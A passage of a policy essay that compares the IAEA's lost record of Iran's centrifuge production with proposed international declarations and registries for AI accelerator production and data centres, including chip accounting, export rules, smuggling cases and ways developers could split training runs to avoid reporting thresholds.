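The deal's inventories gave the Agency the starting balance that the Protocol lacks. If Iran declared 500 tubes in storage and then made 100, inspectors could look for 600 numbered tubes.

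These rules were meant to last 20 years for tubes and bellows and 25 years for concentrate. They were also expensive. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the whole deal and the Protocol at €10.4 million a year. Iran accepted the rules in return for sanctions relief, and most governments would have no comparable reason to let inspectors number their centrifuge parts.

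### How the Agency lost the record

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later, Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out any of them, including the Protocol. The Agency then lost access to the workshops, could no longer check inventories and stopped receiving Iran's annual declarations. In June 2022, Iran removed all the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the Agency had installed under the deal.

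In May 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that after more than four years without these checks, it had irreversibly lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and uranium ore concentrate.

Inspectors who return to Iran can count the rotors they are shown, but they will not know how many there should be. The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reports that diplomats had long expected a new deal to have the Agency draw up a complete baseline of the current programme. Iran could hand over its production records, and the Agency could compare them with purchases of carbon fibre and special steel. This would narrow the range of possible rotor stocks, but probably not enough to restore the old record. South Korea opened its records, and the Agency still could not confirm how much uranium metal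 the country's laboratories had made.

The gap in the record of uranium concentrate was smaller at first, because inspectors still visited the conversion plant at Isfahan, most recently on 21 May 2025, and could account for the uranium that Iran processed there. But they had no record of any concentrate that Iran might have sent elsewhere, and about 6 tonnes of natural uranium is enough for one bomb.

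But uncertainty about centrifuges is more urgent than uncertainty about concentrate. Just before the strikes of June 2025, the Agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If Iran can still reach this material, it can make a bomb without a hidden store of concentrate, provided it has working centrifuges to enrich the material to 90%.

### How quickly the uncertainty grew

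Until June 2025, inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed in Iran's declared enrichment plants. There were more than 20,000, arranged in 125 full-sized cascades (groups of connected machines). But the inspectors could not check whether Iran was keeping other finished centrifuges elsewhere.

The number of installed machines gives a rough idea of how fast Iran could make them. The deal had limited Iran to about 6,100 centrifuges in its two main enrichment plants. If almost all the growth took place in the 4.3 years between February 2021 and June 2025, Iran installed on average:

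(20,000 − 6,100) / 4.3 = about 3,200 centrifuges a year

Suppose that the workshops also made some machines that Iran did not install. If this surplus was a fraction s of the number installed, the unseen stock after t years was:

unseen stock = s × 3,200 × t

| Surplus production | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 320 | 640 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,900 |
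| 100% | 3,200 | 6,400 | 13,800 |

Even a 10% surplus would have produced 1,000 machines in just over three years, enough in the Ruritania example to enrich uranium for one bomb in about 13 months.

These figures are only a rough guide to scale. The estimate of 3,200 a year may be too high, because Iran could reinstall old machines from storage and had already exceeded some of the deal's limits before February 2021. No good evidence supports any particular surplus either. Breakages make the problem worse, because inspectors who could not see the broken machines would have trouble telling their replacements from a secret stock of the same size. If 5% of 20,000 machines failed each year, Iran would need 1,000 replacements.

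Annual declarations under the Protocol would have narrowed the range considerably if Iran had made them honestly. Under the American rounding rule, a declared output of 3,200 machines a year could mean anything from 3,150 to 3,250, so the possible error would grow by about 50 machines a year, or a little over 200 in 4.3 years. But if Iran had understated its output by 10%, the Agency would have had no count of its own to compare with the declaration. The deal's cameras and numbered tubes would have made that lie much harder to sustain, at least in the workshops Iran had declared.

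### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined before the fighting ended on 24 June. The IAEA used satellite images to assess the damage at three centrifuge workshops. The strikes hit one building at the Tehran Research Center, where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, and destroyed two buildings at Karaj, where it made other centrifuge components. They also hit a workshop at Isfahan. The IAEA said it had monitored the Tehran and Karaj workshops under the deal.

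The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. This second round struck Karaj again and also hit the yellowcake plant at Ardakan, according to the Agency, as cited in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows Iran's programme closely.

The strikes presumably reduced Iran's ability to make rotors and uranium concentrate, but they also greatly increased the Agency's uncertainty. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed enrichment plants, so they can no longer count even the installed centrifuges. The same institute estimated that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Some probably survived, according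 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Iran may also have moved equipment before it was hit. On the first day of the strikes, its foreign minister told the Agency that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme, including making components. If Iran had quickly regained a quarter of the rate estimated above, it would have made about 1,200 centrifuges between the June 2025 strikes and December 2026. Satellite images could easily miss this work if it was underground.

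Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the Agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. If the plant has any centrifuges, they are not among those inspectors saw at the three older plants, unless Iran moved them.

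The Agency can therefore say how many centrifuges Iran had installed before the strikes and describe the damage visible in satellite images. In June 2026, it told the Board that it could not provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges, or say whether Iran had stopped making, assembling and testing them. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, so the strikes only partly explain the missing information.

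Iran had not resumed its Protocol declarations by June 2026, and there was no sign that it had done so by early December. In November it told the Agency that discussions about monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September under the basic agreement, but they could not learn anything about rotors or concentrate from that visit.

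### The legal dispute

Iran has a better legal case for no longer applying the Protocol than for withholding information under its basic safeguards agreement. It never ratified the Protocol, and the 2015 nuclear deal recorded Iran's position that it could stop carrying out its commitments if the other side reimposed sanctions. The United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

Western governments rely partly on older Security Council resolutions, which came back into effect in September 2025. These require Iran to suspend enrichment, but only call on it to ratify the Protocol promptly and act in accordance with it. Iran rejects the resolutions' return. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) quotes a letter in which Iran called the measures based on that return "null and void". France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States answered that the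 resolutions are a legal and operational reality, in a joint statement published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Iran argues that attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards under the basic agreement "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Agency replied in February 2026 that Iran's cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats, and that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. In September, the four Western governments cited the Agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged plants. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible".

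Iran's argument is reasonable for the days when bombs were falling, and the Agency itself withdrew its inspectors for safety, but it is a much less convincing reason to withhold documents for more than a year. Iran did not take up the Agency's offer in February 2026 to examine in Tehran the design of the new Isfahan plant, which would not have required anyone to enter a damaged building.

The Board had found Iran in non-compliance with its basic agreement on 12 June 2025. On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes such action as unlikely.

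The dispute was no closer to a solution when the Board met in November. The four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

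Iran also complained to the Agency that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and it asked the Agency to keep Iran's information confidential. Iran had once opened two of the bombed workshops to the Agency's monitoring, though the attackers probably had good intelligence of their own. The Protocol requires states to give the exact address of every rotor workshop. A government that fears an attack may well decide that giving the Agency those addresses is too dangerous, even if it has no secret programme.

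## Declaring AI chip production

The IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges because, for more than four years, nobody outside Iran could see how many rotors its workshops made. Governments would find it easier to track AI accelerators, the chips designed for training or running large AI models, because a handful of firms make nearly all of them and most buyers have no reason to hide them.

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database called *AI Chip Sales* that covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. To add up different models, the group converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*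 (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest.

### From the lithography machine to the server

Nvidia and the other American designers do not make their own chips. Production begins with a lithography machine, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength prints finer patterns. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds dozens of patterned layers over several months. Another machine then cuts the wafer into processors called dies.

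Memory makers stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. An advanced packaging plant then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a shared base. Assemblers put the finished chips into servers, often eight to a server.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, lists the firms in the first four rows below. The other columns are based on Richard Hooper's test of whether an item is necessary for a process and sufficient to show that the process exists.

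| Step | Main firms | Necessary for an accelerator? | Sufficient to show that someone is making accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | Only for the most advanced chips | No, phone and laptop processors need them too |
| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC makes almost all of it | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | For nearly all leading designs | Nearly |
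| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival at a comparable scale | For any chip that uses HBM | Nearly |
| Server assembly | Many, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron | Yes, in practice | Only if the servers contain accelerators |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are the best indicators of AI accelerator production. Some accelerators keep their memory on the processor instead of using HBM, and some supercomputer and network chips use HBM without being accelerators, but both groups are small. A fab is a much worse indicator, because the same production line may make phone processors one week and accelerators the next.

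EUV machines fail the test, but declaring them would still be sensible. Many engineering firms own machines that form rotor tubes, whereas all EUV machines come from ASML and go to a few customers. Declaring where each one is would burden almost nobody and would make a secret fab harder to equip. The list would not cover the production of Huawei's accelerators, which the Chinese company SMIC makes with older lithography machines.

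### A draft list

An accelerator list modelled on Annex I could have six entries:

| Activity | What the state would declare for each location |
|---|---|
| Making accelerator dies | Wafers started and working dies produced, by design |
| Making HBM | Stacks produced and shipped, by customer |
| Packaging processors with HBM | Dies and stacks received, finished chips, rejects and capacity |
| Testing and marking finished accelerators | Serial number, performance and first buyer of each chip |
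| Assembling accelerator servers | Serial numbers received and shipped |
| Installing or moving EUV machines | Location and status of each machine |

Ordinary memory, older lithography machines, general-purpose servers, and power and cooling equipment would stay off the list. All are needed somewhere in the supply chain, but nearly all their buyers have nothing to do with large AI models.

The list needs a definition of an accelerator. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of die. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, about four times the minimum.

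A fab may not know what a customer's die is for. American export rules therefore require fabs and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A declaration could use the same presumption.

The entry for HBM would be especially useful because the memory makers are separate companies from the packaging firm, mostly in other countries. Suppose a packaging plant declares one million accelerators with eight stacks each, while the memory makers declare shipping it 8.4 million stacks, 400,000 more than those accelerators contain. If the plant ruined 3% of the stacks it received, that would account for 252,000 of the extra stacks. The remaining 148,000 would be enough for 18,500 undeclared accelerators, but those stacks might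 also be in a storeroom, which inspectors could check.

Yearly declarations would be much too slow. The world's stock of accelerators has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in the sixteen and a half months that a new workshop can go undeclared under the Protocol. Quarterly reports, which the Protocol already requires for equipment exports, would be a more reasonable minimum.

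A vague description of the "scale of operations" would not be enough, because the declaration is meant to establish how many chips are made. Chip firms would probably object to giving exact figures, as nuclear firms did in 1996, but they have less to keep secret. Nvidia has already disclosed total shipments of its last two main chip generations, and the addresses of the large fabs are public.

TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and could not easily join a treaty. The IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan under a special arrangement that involves the United States, and a chip agreement would need a similar arrangement.

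### Proposals for a chip registry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of who owns each accelerator. An international consortium would count chips at the fabrication plants, for instance with cameras on the key machines. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The wafers and dies would then move to packaging under a chain of custody, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The directory would link each finished chip's unique number to its owner when the chip was delivered, and the owner would have to report any later sale or damage.

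Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory and examine their activity logs for signs of a forbidden training run. This sampling would miss any chips not listed in the directory, so Shavit's scheme depends on the production count.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues for starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly, because every one of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. Safeguards, for example, spread from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The Protocol only partly supports this argument. Governments did extend safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but they have never used their power to amend the list in Annex I. An AI agreement would therefore need more than a legal power to expand its list. It could, for example, require members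 to review the list on a fixed date each year.

Proposals from 2025 differ mainly in how many firms would have to report at first:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make chip manufacturers, fabs and their suppliers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the reports with fab logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies, and some audits would come as a surprise.
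- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would accept reports from only six companies as a start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip could later receive a unique digital identity, followed by a chain of custody and random audits.
- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, combine documents on every transfer with inspectors and cameras at fabs. The inspectors would check whether a plant really had the capacity it claimed, and whether it was making or shipping chips without permission.

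Starting with six companies seems most practical, because it would cover the largest producer and several of the largest owners without asking hundreds of small firms to register. The main weakness is that none of the six is Chinese. The list also leaves out the three HBM makers, and adding them would allow the comparison between memory and packaging with little extra work.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and six included production tracking, but only three included fab inspections. Without inspections, firms' reports to a registry could still be checked against one another, but this check would be weak where one government controls the designer, the fab and the buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking technically sufficient to keep new chips under control, partly because nobody can currently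 build a secret fab for the most advanced chips. They did not assess whether governments or companies would accept it.

### What governments already require

American export licensing already produces some of the information that a registry would need. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, began case-by-case review of licence applications to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must show that the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips they export will not exceed 50% of the TPP they ship to customers in the United States. To show this, an exporter must add up its American deliveries, which comes close to a declaration of volume.

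The bureau tightened its rules on 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP at one data centre or across linked ones:

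12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Before this rule, Chinese companies needed licences to obtain such chips abroad, as the bureau confirmed in guidance dated 31 May 2026, but they could rent the chips more easily.

Congress is considering whether to require that chips be tracked after export. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported accelerators. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, or signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia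 belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. A chip that can reply to a message sent from a known place can at least show roughly how far it is from that place, because the reply cannot travel faster than light.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the "periodic" audits the bill allows would give operators time to hide evidence. This is less of a problem for chips than for most items, because each chip has its own serial number. An operator that has sold 1,000 accelerators cannot pass off other chips as the originals unless it can forge the serial numbers. But it could borrow the originals back for the audit, so surprise visits would still be better.

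Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes three related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports, the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of the four by 3 December 2026 but might add some to the annual defence bill. The head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65%.

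China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some that involve computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing would learn more about technology leaving China, but not how many accelerators Chinese firms make or import.

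All these rules give information to only one government, and American rules give the most detail on chips that leave the United States or pass between foreign owners. An international declaration would also have to cover the chips that American companies make for domestic use, which are a large part of the total.

### Balancing the chip accounts

Chips have one great advantage over uranium ore, which is that anyone can count them exactly. A country's accounts should satisfy:

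opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap = chips installed + chips in storage or transit

The number of chips sold but not yet installed is large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that firms had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes one quarter. A balance that counted only installed chips would have shown 4 million missing, although most of these were presumably on their way to a data centre.

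Take an imaginary country that starts the year with one million accelerators, makes none, imports 900,000, exports 150,000 and scraps 20,000. It should have:

1,000,000 + 0 + 900,000 − 150,000 − 20,000 = 1,730,000

If its companies declare 1,560,000 installed and 150,000 in storage, 20,000 are missing, or a little over 1%.

Whether 20,000 chips matter depends on what someone could do with them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a useful comparison, because most of the models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 needed less. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum at 16-bit precision, the run takes:

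10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) = about 2.9 million chip-days

The 20,000 missing chips could finish it in about five months. The table shows the same calculation for a 1% error in several totals. Output is the growth in cumulative sales, and the 2026 figure assumes that the 3.3-fold annual growth continued.

| Total | H100-equivalents | Hidden by a 1% error | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
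| World sales up to the end of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 14 days |
| World output in 2025 | About 14 million | 140,000 | 21 days |
| World output in 2026 | About 46 million | 460,000 | 6 days |
| Chips attributed to China | 1.12 million | 11,200 | 258 days |

Epoch AI's 90% range for growth puts the 2026 estimate between 34 and 62 million. Anywhere in that range, a 1% error in the world's accounts would hide enough chips for a leading training run, as long as one owner could collect them all in one place and connect them. A 1% error in China's accounts alone would be much less alarming.

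Public estimates are far too rough to detect a 1% error. Epoch AI says most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Its count for Nvidia starts from revenue, which was $111.0 billion for computing products from February to October 2025. If the average chip cost $30,000, that revenue would represent 3.7 million chips, but at $33,000 it would represent about 340,000 fewer. A manufacturer's production records would remove this uncertainty.

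Checking those records could take little work. If 1% of the chips in a registry were not where their owners claimed, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling the registry would not reveal a chip that the factory never registered, so inspectors would need to spend more of their time at the few packaging plants than at the thousands of data centres.

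Scrap is the easiest entry to falsify. If owners retired 5% of 20 million chips in a year, they would write off a million. If they falsely declared a fifth of those destroyed, they could hide 200,000 chips, or 1% of the stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. The rule is sensible and would cost little because large operators already retire equipment in batches.

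### What smuggling cases reveal

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). If an eight-chip server cost $300,000 to $400,000, that sum would correspond to roughly 50,000 to 67,000 accelerators. This is about 0.3% of the world's stock, but about 5% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to China. The diversion is alleged and the price is assumed, but the figures suggest that a single smuggling network can move more than enough chips for a large training cluster.

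Nobody can calculate total leakage from the cases that investigators happened to find. Without delivery records, investigators would also have difficulty telling a smuggled accelerator in a Chinese data centre from a licensed one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) links to a report that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but an approval does not mean that the chips arrived.

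The accounts are weak after the first sale. For example, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, in 2024 over possible diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month that American agents carried out a check in Singapore. If chips were diverted, Nvidia would still have made them openly and could have declared every one correctly. A production declaration alone would not have revealed the loss, because it would have happened after Nvidia sold the chips. Shavit's directory would have given investigators a list of serial numbers to look for in Singapore, perhaps a year earlier.

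### Where chips differ from rotors

A missing centrifuge rotor is only a means of making bomb material. Its owner still needs uranium hexafluoride, hundreds of other centrifuges and a plant, and inspectors might notice any of these. An AI accelerator, by contrast, is itself the resource that governments would want to control. Someone who obtains 20,000 of them needs a building, electricity and networking equipment, all commercially available. A production declaration for chips therefore has to serve the purposes of both the Protocol's manufacturing declaration and the IAEA's nuclear material accounts, and it should be as exact as the accounts.

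The accounts would also start late, because millions of accelerators are already in use. The Protocol does not require countries to declare how many rotors they made before joining, but few had made any. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million units to a named owner and another 1.12 million to China. They call the units chips, but the figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A registry would have to begin with a declaration of existing chips, and later production figures could not reveal any that owners left out.

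Innocent demand for AI chips is also much greater. If a country without an enrichment programme makes rotors, the IAEA has an obvious reason to ask why. But a company that buys 50,000 accelerators might be serving advertisements, designing drugs or renting them to others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Comparing production with a country's known needs works well for heavy water, but would therefore reveal little for AI chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI began to estimate how much computing power five leading developers use, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but others hold most of the world's chips.

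A list left unchanged, as Annex I has been, would go out of date within a few years. The AI 2027 limit of 4,000 TPP is just below the performance of Nvidia's best chip of 2021, and the American limit for case-by-case licences to China is already 21,000. Designers also adapt to limits, and Nvidia has sold special versions of its chips for China. As chips improve, companies will press governments to raise the limit so that fewer products need paperwork. Governments should be reluctant to agree, because many slower chips can replace fewer fast ones. It would be better to keep the limit low, exempt small owners, and have a technical committee update the definition every year without needing the consensus that has blocked the use of Article 16.b.

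*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable measurements exist for predicting harm from AI systems. Counting chips partly avoids this problem, since inspectors can do it without agreeing on whether a model is dangerous. However, the count only shows how much someone could compute, not what they are computing.

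### Whether chips are still the right thing to count

The most serious objection is that the number of chips may be becoming a poorer measure of what an AI developer can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has better information about this than outsiders, who have typically overestimated the computing power behind its models.

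An earlier outside estimate, Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. If the sixfold gain continued, a developer could get the same result with about 4,800 a year later and 800 the year after that:

| Time | H100s needed for the same result | Such clusters hidden by a 1% error in a stock of 20 million |
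|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 7 |
| After one year | 4,800 | About 40 |
| After two years | 800 | About 250 |

By this measure, the accounts would have to become more accurate every year to remain as useful. Shavit expected unregistered old chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, which is true for anyone trying to build the world's best model. But better algorithms let an old chip do more than it could when it was new, so a hidden stock may become more dangerous in absolute terms even as it falls behind the frontier. This makes it more urgent to register existing chips.

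The objection does not identify anything better to count. An algorithm can be a few pages of text, which a company can copy without leaving a trace for an inspector to find. Researchers also discover better algorithms largely by running experiments, which is presumably one reason Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with a million chips will usually be ahead of one with the same algorithms and ten thousand chips.

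Chip declarations are therefore likely to remain useful for identifying who could train the most capable models, since those developers will probably want every chip they can get. They will become steadily less useful for showing that nobody has reproduced a model from two years earlier. An agreement to limit the few leading developers could reasonably rely on declarations, but one meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability could not do so for long, even if the accounts were accurate to within 1%.

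## Declaring data centres

A chip registry would link each accelerator to an owner, but inspectors would also need to know which building to visit. The Additional Protocol's site declaration gives them this information for nuclear plants, with a map and descriptions of the buildings. A data centre declaration could include both, along with figures on power, cooling and chips.

| Field | What the state would declare | What inspectors could compare it with |
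|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A map with coordinates, including land held for expansion | Satellite images, planning permits |
| Buildings | Use and floor area, storey by storey | Satellite images, earlier declarations |
| Power | Capacity of the grid connection and of generators on the site, and actual consumption | Records of the electricity company |
| Cooling | Number, type and capacity of the cooling units on each building | Satellite images |
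| Accelerators | Number, model, memory and serial numbers, by building | The chip registry |
| Networks | Capacity of the links to other data centres | Records of telecoms companies |
| Operator and tenants | Who runs the site, who owns the chips and who rents large amounts of computing | Contracts and invoices |

Several of these figures constrain one another. Suppose that a state declares a campus with 20,000 H100s and a 40 MW grid connection. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the load of one H100 at about 1 kW, including its share of the server, and adds 60% for cooling:

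20,000 × 1 kW × 1.6 = 32 MW

The remaining 8 MW could run 5,000 more H100s. If efficient cooling added only 30%, the declared chips would need 26 MW, and the other 14 MW could run nearly 11,000 more. An inspector therefore needs the cooling figures to interpret the power figures. Actual consumption is more informative than capacity, because the operator may have ordered a large connection for halls it has yet to build. But chips that are switched off use no power, and only a count of serial numbers would reveal them.

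### What to borrow from the nuclear rules

A building can be part of a nuclear site no matter who owns it, and data centres need this rule even more because many landlords rent halls to several companies that bring their own servers. If every owner could keep up to 16 H100s without reporting them, five companies with 15 each could put 75 in one room and declare nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would close this gap by treating all chips in the same place as one cluster.

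The rule on essential services would also cover the substation, the cooling plant and any gas turbines, even if another company ran them from a neighbouring plot. The turbines matter most, because a site that generates its own power can use far more electricity than the grid company's records show.

A closed nuclear plant remains a site until nobody can use its essential equipment. An empty data hall should also count as a site if it still has its power and cooling, since an operator could refill it quickly. Epoch AI's directory entry for one data centre, *Huawei Horinger*, allows three months to install servers in a finished building.

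Yearly updates would be too slow for data centres, as they would be for chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power at this campus in Inner Mongolia rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August. Under the Protocol's schedule, the update due on 15 May 2026 would have covered 2025 and given the lower figure, and the next would not be due until May 2027. The draft treaty's 90-day interval seems about right.

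### Renting, splitting and switching

A nuclear site declaration works partly because people have to be at a reactor or hot cell to use it, whereas a company can use a data centre from another continent. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China can reach through cloud services at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is close to the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. If each country declared only the data centres on its own territory, China's declaration could be accurate and still leave out nearly half of the computing power available to its companies.

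Host countries would therefore have to declare large tenants, which the Protocol does not require even for a building that holds centrifuges. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which cloud companies identify their customers, or something similar. Tenants come and go within hours, so declaring those whose rentals over a quarter exceed a limit would work better than listing the tenants on a given day. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.5 million H100-days at 8-bit precision, half as many as at 16-bit. If the limit were 100,000 H100-days a quarter, a developer would have to split the run among at least four cloud companies to complete it within a year without being declared, which resellers and front companies would make easier.

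A state could also declare the data centre capacity its companies rent abroad, just as the Protocol requires it to declare the fuel cycle research it funds anywhere in the world. The Agency could then compare that declaration with the host state's.

Training can also be split across several sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips, or island, trains its own full copy of the model for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. Parshall calculated how many islands of 16 H100s someone would need to finish a run within two years.

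| Size of the run (operations) | If splitting cost nothing | With the cost of splitting | If each island also kept to the draft treaty's memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| 10²⁶ | 124 | 131 | 298 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,235 | 1,313 | 33,838 |

Splitting the work adds only about 6% to the number of sites. The memory limit of 1,280 GB per island hinders the largest run far more, because a model that fits in so little memory needs much more training to perform as well as a larger one. This is a good reason to declare memory as well as speed, although a government with enough skilled technicians could solder extra memory onto its chips.

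Under the draft treaty, chips that are networked to work together count as a single cluster, however far apart they are. An honest operator could follow this rule by listing the other sites that take part in a run, but inspectors might not be able to find sites that a dishonest operator left off the list.

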